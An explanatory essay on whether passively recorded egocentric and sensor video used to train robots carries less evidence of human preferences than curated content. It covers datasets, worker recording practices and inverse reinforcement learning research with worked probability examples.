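# Does passively captured sensor data carry weaker value signals than human-curated content?

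## What is passively captured data, and how much of it is used to train AI?

Passive capture is recording that runs without a person deciding, moment by moment, what is worth recording. Examples include a shop's security camera, a dashcam, a robot that logs its own sensors, and a head-mounted camera that a worker wears for a whole shift. AI developers trained most of today's systems on text, photographs and videos that people chose to make and publish. That is now changing, mostly because of robots. In 2025 and 2026, companies began to gather first-person recordings of ordinary physical work on a very large scale, because robot makers think the internet holds too few of them. This shift raises the question of whether footage that nobody selected holds less evidence of what people want.

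*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"; 易, 2026) describes a seamstress, under the pseudonym Zhang Li, at a garment factory in China that handed out headlamp-like devices with a small camera at the front. Anyone who wears one through normal work earns an extra 10 yuan (roughly $1.40) an hour. Zhang Li lays out, folds and stitches cloth as before, and the camera records all of it. By contrast, a cook filming a video on how to fold dumplings might pick the dish, reshoot the fold when the dough tears, cut the eight minutes of waiting for water to boil, and put the result online.

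Someone chose to make the cook's video and kept only the parts they thought were worth a viewer's time, whereas Zhang Li's footage records whatever happened while the camera was on. A model trained on cooks' videos therefore also takes in many human judgements about what matters and what counts as done well. Footage from the sewing line lacks those judgements, and collecting more of it doesn't add them. If AI systems get part of their understanding of what people want from such judgements, then a move towards cameras that record continuously would weaken that understanding. Developers might not notice, because their tests measure whether a robot can complete a task, such as folding a towel.

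The camera also records corrections, which the strongest version of this worry leaves out. When Zhang Li sees a crooked seam and unpicks it, the recording is evidence that somebody wants straight seams.

### Terms

A *value signal* is anything in a training example that makes one hypothesis about what people want more likely than another. The unpicked seam is a value signal, and so is the cook's decision to reshoot the torn dumpling, although a viewer never sees the torn one and has to infer the cook's standard from the remaining footage.

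*Curated content* is material that a person chose to make, keep, publish or include in a dataset. The definition is deliberately broad and overlaps with passive capture. If a company sorts through a thousand hours of passively recorded factory video and keeps six hundred, those six hundred hours are both passively captured and curated.

Training usually has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers train a model broadly on a large corpus. In *post-training*, they adapt it to a task or to the behavior they want. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining for robots as the stage that benefits from coverage, meaning many scenes, objects and ways of handling them, and post-training as the stage that fits the model to one robot's body, cameras and tasks. Developers mostly use video of people at work for pretraining.

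Two kinds of model learn from this data. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, often given an action, such as how a cup will move if a gripper pushes it. A *robot policy* maps what a robot senses, and often an instruction, to its next actions, such as pushing the cup. Some newer systems do both, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls these world-action models.

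### Three choices behind a recording

Much of the confusion about "passive" data clears up when we separate three decisions: what to do, whether to record it, and what to keep or publish. People's actions and the results provide *behavioural evidence* about their preferences. Decisions to record, keep and publish provide *selection evidence*. Security camera footage can contain a lot of behavioural evidence but almost no selection evidence, and the worry above concerns only selection evidence.

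| Source | What to do | Whether to record | What to keep or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | Passers-by decide, for their own reasons | The owner decides once, at installation | Usually nobody; new footage overwrites old |
| Dashcam | The driver decides | The driver decides once, and the camera starts with the car | Usually nobody, unless there is a crash |
| Robot log | A person sets the task; software picks the motions | An engineer decides once | An engineer's storage rule |
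| Always-on head camera | The wearer, within the job | Often the employer, once a shift | The data company |
| Paid recording of a named task | The wearer, from the tasks on offer | The wearer, each time | The wearer uploads; the company accepts or rejects |
| Teleoperated demonstration | The lab sets the task; the operator picks the motions | The lab, each time | The lab |
| Uploaded video | The person on screen | That person or a companion, for that occasion | The uploader |
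| Edited tutorial | The maker, with viewers in mind | The maker, shot by shot | The maker, cut by cut |

(*Teleoperation* means that a person controls a robot remotely, often to record demonstrations for training.)

Who made the choices matters more than how many there were. When a cook cuts a scene from a video, the cut tells us something about what cooks and their viewers care about. When a data company deletes sewing footage because the hands left the frame, the deletion reflects what robot makers want to buy. That is also a human choice, and a lot of money depends on it, but it is a poor guide to how the seamstress would rank the moments of her day.

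Robotics engineers tend to sort their data by criteria other than who decided to record it and why. Ye and colleagues arrange it as a pyramid, ordered by how directly a robot can use the data and how cheaply a lab can get more of it. Recordings from real robots are at the top, followed by demonstrations with handheld grippers, first- and third-person video of people, simulation, and general images and text from the web. The word "passive" can also mislead in this literature. Ma and colleagues write that a lab can harvest web data passively, but the people who filmed and uploaded the videos chose to do so.

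### Passive by degrees

Hardly any large dataset of human work sits at either end of the table. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), for example, falls in the middle. Its 12,227 contributors strapped phones to their heads and recorded their own work in their own workshops, building sites and kitchens. Each recording has a named task, so contributors know what they are supposed to show, but they work without a script or staging, amid their own clutter and with their own tools. The wearer decides to record but does not decide second by second what is worth filming.

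Afterwards, a vision-language model, which reads images and text together, goes through each recording and keeps only the segments where the hands perform the named task. Further steps cut long stretches without hands and remove children, other people's faces and private documents. By the model's estimate, about 97% of the published 10,124 hours is on task. There are sound reasons for each cut, but a bricklayer who stops to help a colleague, or argues about whether the wall is good enough, probably does so with hands idle and a face in view. Those minutes are the most likely to be removed, though they might be better evidence of what people value than the bricklaying is.

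The Chinese retailer JD.com collects data in a similar way, but in shorter clips. Its research arm, Joy Future Academy, built *EgoLive* (2026), a dataset of 1,680 hours of video that recruited operators filmed in homes, shops and pharmacies. A typical video lasts one to three minutes and shows a single continuous activity. Someone has to decide when each clip starts and stops, so this footage is less passively captured than footage from a camera that runs all day.

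Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays the public to film chores and jobs through an app called Index. Contributors pick a task before they record. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, automatic filters then screen the video, analysts look for cheating, and the company discards segments too similar to ones it already has. Task quotas also make the mix of activities more even than it is in ordinary life. If people wash dishes every day and change a car's oil twice a year, raw footage would reflect that difference, and a quota would partly erase it.

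### How much there is

The largest collection that is close to passive is Egocentric-100K, which the startup Build AI released in 2025. It has 100,405 hours of first-person, or *egocentric*, video of factory and manual labour. Ma and colleagues give the number of workers as 14,228, so each recorded about seven hours on average, or roughly one shift, compared with 50 minutes a person in HubEgo-100K. The average doesn't prove that anyone recorded a whole shift without a break, but it is consistent with people putting on cameras and forgetting about them. Ego4D, the best-known academic collection of daily-life video, has 3,670 hours, and Ma and colleagues put the entire public supply of teleoperated robot data at about 20,000 hours. Teleoperation is slow to scale because every hour needs a robot, a control rig, a trained operator and a staged scene.

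*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) is the biggest corpus in the field, ten times larger than Egocentric-100K, but it is mostly curated content. It contains one million hours of video of people doing things, over 800,000 of them in first person, so that total is not a measure of passive capture. Deng and Zhou got most of the video from the web, by searching video platforms for keywords and crawling whole channels, and added existing datasets and some footage of their own. Most of HumanNet therefore exists because someone filmed it and posted it. Deng and Zhou also removed "passively observational" sources and clips in which human motion is incidental.

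Companies plan to collect even more. Cao Peng, chairman of JD.com's technical committee, told a conference in November 2026 that the company aims to collect more than 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years, plus over a million hours of robot data (Yicai Global, *China's JD.Com Puts Embodied AI at Core of Strategic Layout*, 2026). Its own frontline staff and partner firms will do the recording. 罗 (2026), in *WAIC 2026丨京东的"高质量具身智能数据生意*, reports that the company may mobilise up to 600,000 people, and that collectors in the city of Suqian already record while they wipe tables and fold clothes. Spread over 600,000 people, ten million hours is about 17 hours each, or a couple of days of work. Progress is hard to judge because 钛媒体's *京东披露全球最大具身数采中心进展* reports more than 100,000 work tasks across some 100 kinds of setting but gives no total in hours.

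When Figure announced its Index app in August 2026, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, the app takes in 43,200 hours a day and would exceed the size of Egocentric-100K in under two and a half days. Figure had by then paid contributors $15 million, and it committed to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year. 易 reports that uploads had reached 37.5 million videos by October, up from 16 million at launch. These figures do not show how much of the video remains after filtering. A smaller company, Memories.ai, told Fortune that its gig workers recorded over a million hours in one month of testing and that it wants ten million by March 2027. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) relays the company's claim that its customers include three of the top five frontier AI labs, which the company would not name.

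Developers are already training on such video. Nvidia pretrained its robot model GR00T 2, released on 9 November 2026, on more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video, along with gripper demonstrations and teleoperated data, according to 易. Figure pretrained its Helix 2.5 model on Index and then adapted it to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026). Both companies say the human video made their robots better at their tasks. However, these totals don't measure value signals, because they count an hour of someone choosing how to live the same as an hour of someone repeatedly screwing on bottle tops.

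### How people come to be recorded

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes work at the data company Objectways in Karur, a textile city in southern India. Young men wearing head cameras use robot-like claws to screw bottle tops on and off about 100 times, while upstairs a woman chops onions in a fake kitchen. The company also pays Americans to film their own housework, partly because Americans eat off ceramic plates, which a robot trained to grip Indian steel plates would break.

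Payment changes what people do in front of the camera. 易 tried a Chinese platform that pays only for the minutes its reviewers accept. Reviewers reject footage with a blocked lens, irregular movements or an unfinished task. 易 spent half an hour wiping tables and doing similar chores, had twenty-odd minutes accepted, and earned less than 10 yuan. A person who depends on that income will soon learn to move in ways the reviewers accept, so the recordings will reflect the platform's rules as well as how the person cleans tables.

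Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, signed up vendors at a Bengaluru market on a spoken agreement. An Instawork employee said the job starts with finding places and occupations with varied everyday activity, so a recruiter had judged these stalls worth recording before any camera was on.

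Factory workers often have less say. openDemocracy's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* draws on interviews with 20 workers from two garment companies near Delhi. A startup called Egolab supplied head cameras there in 2026, and nobody told the workers why they should wear them. Build AI, the company behind the Egocentric-100K dataset, bought Egolab around the same time. The dataset dates from 2025, so these workers are unlikely to be in it.

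In October 2026, an NPR reporter watched three men hand out GoPros and smart glasses at the Texworth factory in Karur. One of the devices went to Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, who was packing aprons into plastic. She works six days a week, from about nine to six, for $90 a month, and this was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She learned from NPR that the footage was for training robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Other workers sign up to be recorded for hourly pay, but other people made the decision to record Kirubakaran, so it isn't evidence of what she finds worth showing. Her packing mostly shows how her employer wants aprons packed. Even her staying in the job is hard to read as a preference, because she told NPR it is the only work she knows how to do.

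## How do people's actions and surroundings reveal what they want?

People make choices all day. A cook tastes the soup and adds salt, or a driver takes a longer road to avoid a steep hill. The case for passive capture is that a camera left running records far more of these choices than anyone would deliberately film and publish. To use them, though, a developer needs a way to infer what people wanted from what they did.

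The standard way to infer what people want from what they do is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a *reward function* from recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that scores well. A typical inverse algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone with those preferences would act, compares that with the recording, and adjusts the function until the two match. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside a branch of economics in which researchers solve nearly the same equations to learn, for example, how Danish car buyers would respond to a lower tax.

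The largest published application uses records that nobody made to teach a model. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and safety from trips they took with navigation switched on. Rawat and Rust put the number of trips at 110 million. For car journeys worldwide, the learned reward function predicted the traveller's exact route about 50% of the time, against 43% for a manually designed formula. So logs of ordinary behaviour contain preferences that a model can learn. But the score measures only whether the system predicts what people do, so a correctly predicted motorway route counts as a success even if the driver regrets taking it every morning. Some drivers were presumably also following the app's directions.

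Researchers have also tried the method with wearable cameras. The algorithm in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) tracks the goals a wearer achieves and uses them to predict where that person will go and what they will do next.

### How much a single choice reveals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formula that tells us how strong such evidence is. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. The *option set*, C, contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding*, ψ (psi), maps each option to the outcome it leads to, because the reward function r scores outcomes. For a walk across a room the grounding is trivial, since the option and the outcome are the same path. For pressing a robot's off switch, it has to spell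 out what the robot would do next. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The exponential turns scores into positive numbers, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best.

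Suppose someone is crossing a room with a vase in the way. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the long route takes 6 steps and spares it. Each step subtracts one point from a route's score, and β is 1. If the person values the vase at 5 points, the short route scores −9 and the long route −6, so the probability that they take the long route is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−9)), or 0.95. If they place no value on the vase, the scores are −4 and −6, and the probability falls to 0.12.

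Now we see them take the long route. That favours "cares about the vase" over "doesn't care" by 0.95 to 0.12, or about 8 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this with what we believed before:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability we gave a reward function beforehand, P(r | c) is its probability now, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If we started from even odds, we should now be 89% confident that this person cares about vases. If we started by thinking that one person in ten cares about them, we should now be 47% confident.

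The odds depend a lot on β. For a distracted person with a β of 0.1, the same walk favours caring by only 1.3 to 1. Repeated decisions strengthen the evidence, and at the earlier β, two separate decisions to go the long way favour caring by about 64 to 1. But if someone chose a route years ago and now walks it out of habit, all the walks the camera records reflect a single decision.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the camera was on. The decision to film would be a separate choice, with its own set of options. An hour of unselected kitchen footage might contain hundreds of small choices, and even weak evidence adds up when the ratios multiply. If a model can interpret those choices, passive capture could provide a lot of behavioural evidence.

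Current models can only partly infer what people want from their actions and surroundings. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed models three first-person videos from simulated homes, offices and shops, in which a person followed unstated preferences, such as keeping perishables in the fridge. The model then had to plan a vaguely worded task in a new room, and the researchers counted how many edits would turn its plan into the right one. On preferences about how to store and handle things, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.7 edits off when it planned straight from the videos, 4.3 off when it first put the preference into words, and 0.2 off when the researchers told it the preference. Misreading the videos explains only some of this error, because GPT-5.5 was still 2.4 edits off when it worked from an exact log of the actions and first put the preference into words.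 Real footage is probably harder, since the preferences in this test came from a list of 290 the researchers had drawn up.

### What a room reveals afterwards

We can infer the choice even if no camera recorded it. Suppose our only evidence is a photograph, taken later, that shows the same person on the far side of the room and the vase intact. If there were only two routes, they must have taken the long one, so the photograph provides the same 8 to 1 evidence.

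Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. A robot arrives in a place where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time, and it sees only how things stand now. For each candidate reward function, RLSP considers every sequence of actions that could have led to this state and adds up their probabilities:

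P(state | r) = Σ P(past | r)

RLSP then adjusts the reward function in small steps to make the observed state as probable as possible. If Alice has been walking around a vase for a while, the vase is unlikely to still be intact unless she cares about it, so when RLSP observes an intact vase, it penalizes breaking it.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid-like rooms. In each room, the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted, and the robot acted on a mixture of the instructions and the reward function it inferred.

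| Room | What the robot saw | What the instructions left out | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | An intact vase near Alice's path | Sparing the vase | Walked around it |
| Toy train | An intact train moving along a track | Sparing the train | Kept out of its way |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had started empty | The whole task | Picked more apples |
| Batteries | One of two batteries gone, and a train still running | Keeping the train running | Put in the other battery |
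| Far-away vase | An intact vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Sparing the vase | Broke it |

The apple basket is the most striking case because the robot had no instructions and worked out its task from two apples. None of the three rival methods harvested any apples. One of them, which penalised any change from the starting state, also broke the toy train at once to stop it from moving. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted.

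The failure with the far-away vase follows from the earlier arithmetic. Suppose there is a fifty-fifty chance that the person in our example never crossed the room. An intact vase then favours the view that they care about it by only about 1.7 to 1. If we are certain they had no reason to go near it, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the intact vase is no evidence. In the test, the robot was given Alice's starting point, the bottom left corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal passed the vase. When Shah and colleagues hid her starting point, the robot did better, though partly by luck. It avoided the vase because its calculation now included starting points from which she would have had to walk around it.

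How long Alice spent there also matters. Two apples picked in a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, but if RLSP is run on the assumption that she had 100 time steps to pick them, it infers that she hardly cares about them. A continuous recording removes this guesswork because, unlike a single photograph, it shows when she started and what else she did.

Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. They gave the robot the *dynamics*, meaning how the world responds to each action, and hand-coded the features Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases. Without the dynamics, it would have been hard for the robot to distinguish what Alice had arranged from what would have happened anyway.

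Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-coded features with learned ones and avoided listing every possible past. They trained neural networks to guess which action and which earlier state led to the present one. The algorithm uses these guesses to simulate a past, then simulates forwards under its current reward function, and adjusts the reward function until the two agree. From a single state of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to make the cheetah balance in much the same way, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. When the task was to make the cheetah run backwards, a much simpler rule that rewarded making the world resemble the observed state worked better. Given one state, that rule scored 12,443 points and the full algorithm 5,730, while a policy trained on the true reward function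 scored 13,361.

Inferring what people want from a photograph of a kitchen would be harder. The algorithm needed a simulator, and the single state it was given included the speed of every joint. The cheetah's skills also came from software, so the experiment shows that a state can reveal a goal, but it didn't test any human values. Lindner and colleagues point out two further problems with real homes. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, and several people usually shape a room together, each limited by what the others do.

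### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Zhang Li, the seamstress with the head camera, unpicks a crooked seam. She may like straight seams, or she may only want to avoid trouble with an inspector later. Her hands would move the same way in both cases.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of a person's reward function their behaviour leaves undetermined. Suppose a person can be in n situations and has k possible actions in each. A reward function then consists of n × k numbers. Perfect footage would give us the frequency of every action in every situation, but the frequencies in each situation have to add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. With 100 situations and five actions, footage supplies 400 independent numbers for a reward function of 500. Whatever values we assign to being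 in each situation, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour. This holds even if we know how actions lead from one situation to another, how noisy the person's choices are and how heavily they discount the future. More footage of the same kind doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains "even in the limit of infinite data" (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

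For some purposes this is harmless. A robot that takes over Zhang Li's work in her own factory can unpick crooked seams without knowing why she did. But Rawat and Rust show that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. In a factory without an inspector, for example, it matters whether she liked straight seams for their own sake. Rawat and Rust also cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever reward function we pick.

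Observing people in varied settings partly solves this problem. Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover the reward function up to a constant if we observe the same preferences in two sufficiently different environments. This is a reason to follow one person through many settings, such as the factory, the market and their own kitchen. Most of today's large datasets instead record each person for a few hours or less, usually at work.

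*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that no amount of variety solves. Cao and colleagues assume we know how people turn preferences into actions, but real people forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, and we don't know in advance exactly how. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the process, including biases, that turns what someone wants into what they do. They prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

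The vase example shows how this can happen. A person might enjoy every step, gain 5 points from breaking the vase, and reliably pick the worse option, so that their β is −1. Because the minus signs cancel out, this person takes the long route with probability 0.95, the same as the person who loves the vase.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the reversed one. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. To reject these explanations, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about people that observation alone can't supply. Humans must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests.

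This result applies to all behaviour, including a cook's decision to post a video, so it doesn't count against passive capture in particular. But passive recordings may be worth more to a model that has also trained on curated content. People write a lot about regret, temptation and mistakes, and a model trained on such text may already have roughly the right assumptions for interpreting raw footage.

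### Orders and mistakes

Now suppose a manager has told a worker to take the long route around the vase, and the worker would lose 20 points for disobeying. The worker will take the long route almost every time whether or not they care about the vase, so the walk is no evidence that they do. A system that doesn't know about the order will still calculate 8 to 1 for each walk. Its error grows with more footage, and after ten such walks it will put the odds at about a billion to one in favor of the worker caring about the vase.

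*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that if a model leaves out something that shaped people's choices, the reward function it learns can treat their beliefs and constraints as preferences. The long walks are still evidence that the manager wants the vase intact. Much of the new first-person video has the same problem because it comes from workplaces.

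Random mistakes obscure people's preferences less than orders do, as long as the model accounts for the mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, accurately inferred preferences from behaviour that only imperfectly satisfied them, then found ways of acting that satisfied them better.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to handle. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated someone who was still learning to get around a small grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a 4% probability. An algorithm that assumed the person's behaviour was already settled gave it barely more than 4% after 181 attempts. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people can end up with a worse reward function than a designer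 would have written by hand.

Yet learners can also reveal more than experts. In another of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana at random. Someone experienced has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they want. A beginner who gets a banana and then switches to the other action shows that they wanted an apple. Unedited recordings keep the clumsy early attempts that a tutorial would cut, which is an advantage if the model can recognise a beginner.

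All of these methods need a person to have acted at some point. An empty kitchen still holds plenty of evidence about what people want, because someone chose where to keep the knives, but a camera pointed at the open sea records very little. People can also value things that no one arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. We want it in the air, but RLSP would not infer this, because human action didn't put it there.

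## What does the choice to record or to demonstrate add?

When Zhang Li unpicks a seam, she gives evidence about how she wants the seam to be, regardless of who switched on her camera. The cook who films dumplings gives further evidence by deciding that the fold is worth filming. We can treat that decision as a choice among options, like the walk around the vase. Similarly, in Jeon and colleagues' framework, a person's choice between kinds of feedback, such as demonstrating a task or comparing two attempts at it, also counts as evidence of what they want.

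### Evidence from a chosen clip

Suppose a model gets a single clip from someone's life. Let x be the event in the clip, H a hypothesis about what the person wants, and S the fact that the event made it into the recording. If H is true, the probability that a recorded event is x is

P(x | S, H) = P(x | H) · P(S | x, H) / P(S | H)

Here P(x | H) is how often x happens in the life of someone with those preferences, P(S | x, H) is how often they record x when it happens, and P(S | H) is the share of all events they record. To compare two hypotheses, we divide one version of the formula by the other:

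P(x | S, H₁) / P(x | S, H₂) = [P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)] × [P(S | x, H₁) / P(S | x, H₂)] × [P(S | H₂) / P(S | H₁)]

The first bracket is behavioural evidence, and the other two together are selection evidence. An always-on camera is equally likely to record every event, so P(S | x, H) equals P(S | H), the last two brackets cancel, and only behavioural evidence remains. The decision to install the camera may still reveal something. For example, a shopkeeper who points one at the till probably worries about theft, but that is a single choice, and recording more footage doesn't add to the evidence it provides.

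In a made-up example, shared meals are 1% of the events in everyone's life. People who value them film half of their shared meals and 0.5% of everything else, while indifferent people film 1% of all events. Both groups film about 1% of their lives, so the amount of footage doesn't distinguish them. But meals make up half the clips from people who value them and only 1% of the clips from the others, so one clip of a meal favours "values shared meals" over "indifferent" by about 50 to 1. A clip of anything else favours "indifferent" by about 2 to 1. If everyone had worn an always-on camera instead, shared meals would be 1% of the footage from both groups, and a random clip would favour neither hypothesis unless the person's behaviour at the table showed how much they valued the meal.

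The result reverses for washing-up. Suppose nobody ever chooses to film it, and that people who value a clean kitchen wash up after 95% of meals, while other people do so after 30%. If an always-on camera shows someone washing up after three meals, and each time was a separate decision, the footage favours "values a clean kitchen" by (0.95 / 0.30)³, or about 32 to 1. The camera also records lapses. If the person leaves the dishes after one of the three meals, the evidence becomes very weak and points slightly the other way. Clips that people chose to film would contain no washing-up, so they would provide no evidence about this preference.

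The stronger kind of footage therefore depends on the preference being learned. Chosen clips are better evidence when people film what they care about, and always-on footage is better when their preferences show up in chores that nobody thinks worth filming. These odds assume an ideal learner that knows all the rates. A neural network trained to predict the next video frame may extract much less information about values.

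### What the clips leave out

Curated clips are harder to interpret because they don't show what people left out. Suppose half of someone's uploads show shared meals. That person might rarely eat with others and film it eagerly when they do, or they might live in a barracks, eat every meal in company, and film 1% of everything that happens. To tell which is true, we need to know how often they share meals, which an always-on camera could record.

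More clips of the same kind would not solve this. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that statisticians can estimate the error in a random sample of images and reduce it by sampling more. If the images were collected in some other way, statisticians have to assume that the missing cases resemble the ones they have, which they can't check because they never see the missing cases. Goldman and Tsotsos discuss testing image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to inferring preferences from uploads.

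They describe one situation in which a collection could count as a random sample. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can stand in for a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, but not of other hospitals'. Similarly, a year of footage from an always-on camera in one kitchen is a good guide to that kitchen only.

A continuous log in which the wearer marks the moments they want to save would provide evidence from both what they do and what they choose to save. In the example above, each saved meal would count 50 to 1 in favour of "prizes shared meals", and each unsaved meal about 2 to 1 against. The log would also show the washing-up. However, the wearer would have to mark the moments themselves, rather than a data company's filter doing it.

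### Showing and doing

People can also change what they do on camera so that a viewer learns more from it. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people simply doing a task with people trying to teach it. For example, someone cooking chicken for dinner does it as efficiently as possible, but someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing their hands in full view, to signal that raw chicken must not touch the other food.

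Ho and colleagues model this in three steps, which are easiest to follow with an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019). A robot has to infer whether people may walk on the grass, given that they may walk on the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who is just trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either.

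The first step of the model describes this ordinary behaviour, which Ho and colleagues call doing. In the second step, an observer applies Bayes' rule to it. Starting from even odds, an observer who sees someone on the grass is certain that grass is allowed, and one who sees someone on the pavement thinks there is a one in three chance that it is. In the third step, a teacher anticipates these inferences and favours the paths that would lead the observer to the truth:

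P_showing(path | r) = P_observing(r | path)^α / Σ P_observing(r | path′)^α

The sum runs over every possible path, r is the true reward function, and α (alpha) is how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. If grass is allowed, the grass path gets a weight of 1 and the pavement a weight of one third raised to the power α. The teacher walks on the grass 75% of the time at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2, compared with 50% for someone who isn't teaching.

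A learner who knows the walker is teaching can also infer more from the choice of pavement. At α = 2, a teacher who takes the pavement provides evidence of 10 to 1 that the grass is forbidden, compared with 2 to 1 for an ordinary walker.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach in this way in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching their moves. If the correct goal was in the top right corner and another possible goal was in the bottom right, moving up and then right would show an observer the goal sooner than moving right and then up. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared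 with 1.05 for the other group. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

The second experiment is closer to learning a preference. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and stepping on each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task went straight to the goal, while those showing it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. When Ho and colleagues gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it estimated the tiles' true values more accurately from the showing group's paths, even though it treated every path as ordinary behaviour rather than teaching.

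People also learned more from the demonstrations. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched a single path from the second experiment and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who was demonstrating. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. So most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did, and less from observers knowing why they did it.

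These experiments tested whether an observer can recover what someone is trying to achieve, which is more relevant to values than whether a robot can fold a towel. However, the preferences were artificial, because the researchers decided which colours were bad and paid participants two cents a point. Detours over safe tiles also carried no penalty, whereas a cook who repeats a fold for the camera uses extra time and dough. Finally, the algorithm could explain a path only by the values of the tiles. An algorithm that allowed other explanations might have wrongly inferred that people valued walking in circles for its own sake.

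### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

If people reveal more when they teach, a model that assumes they are teaching can draw stronger conclusions. Milli and Dragan examined what happens when that assumption is wrong. They call a robot *literal* if it assumes that people are just doing a task, and *pedagogic* if it assumes that they are teaching. They proved the following ranking, which allows ties, for any situation in which the person and the robot have the same payoff, such as how accurately the robot infers the person's goal.

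| | The person is teaching | The person is just doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes teaching | Best | Worst |
| The robot assumes doing | Second best | Third best |

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot by definition makes the best possible use of a teacher's behaviour, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. Teaching means adapting to the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task. The literal robot is by definition the best with someone who is just doing the task, so the pedagogic robot can do no better with that person.

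The grass example shows why the last pairing is bad. A robot that expects a perfect teacher sees someone on the pavement and becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. But an ordinary walker takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed. A literal robot watching a teacher makes the milder error of drawing a weaker conclusion than it could have.

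Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, mistaking doing for teaching was worse than the reverse. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

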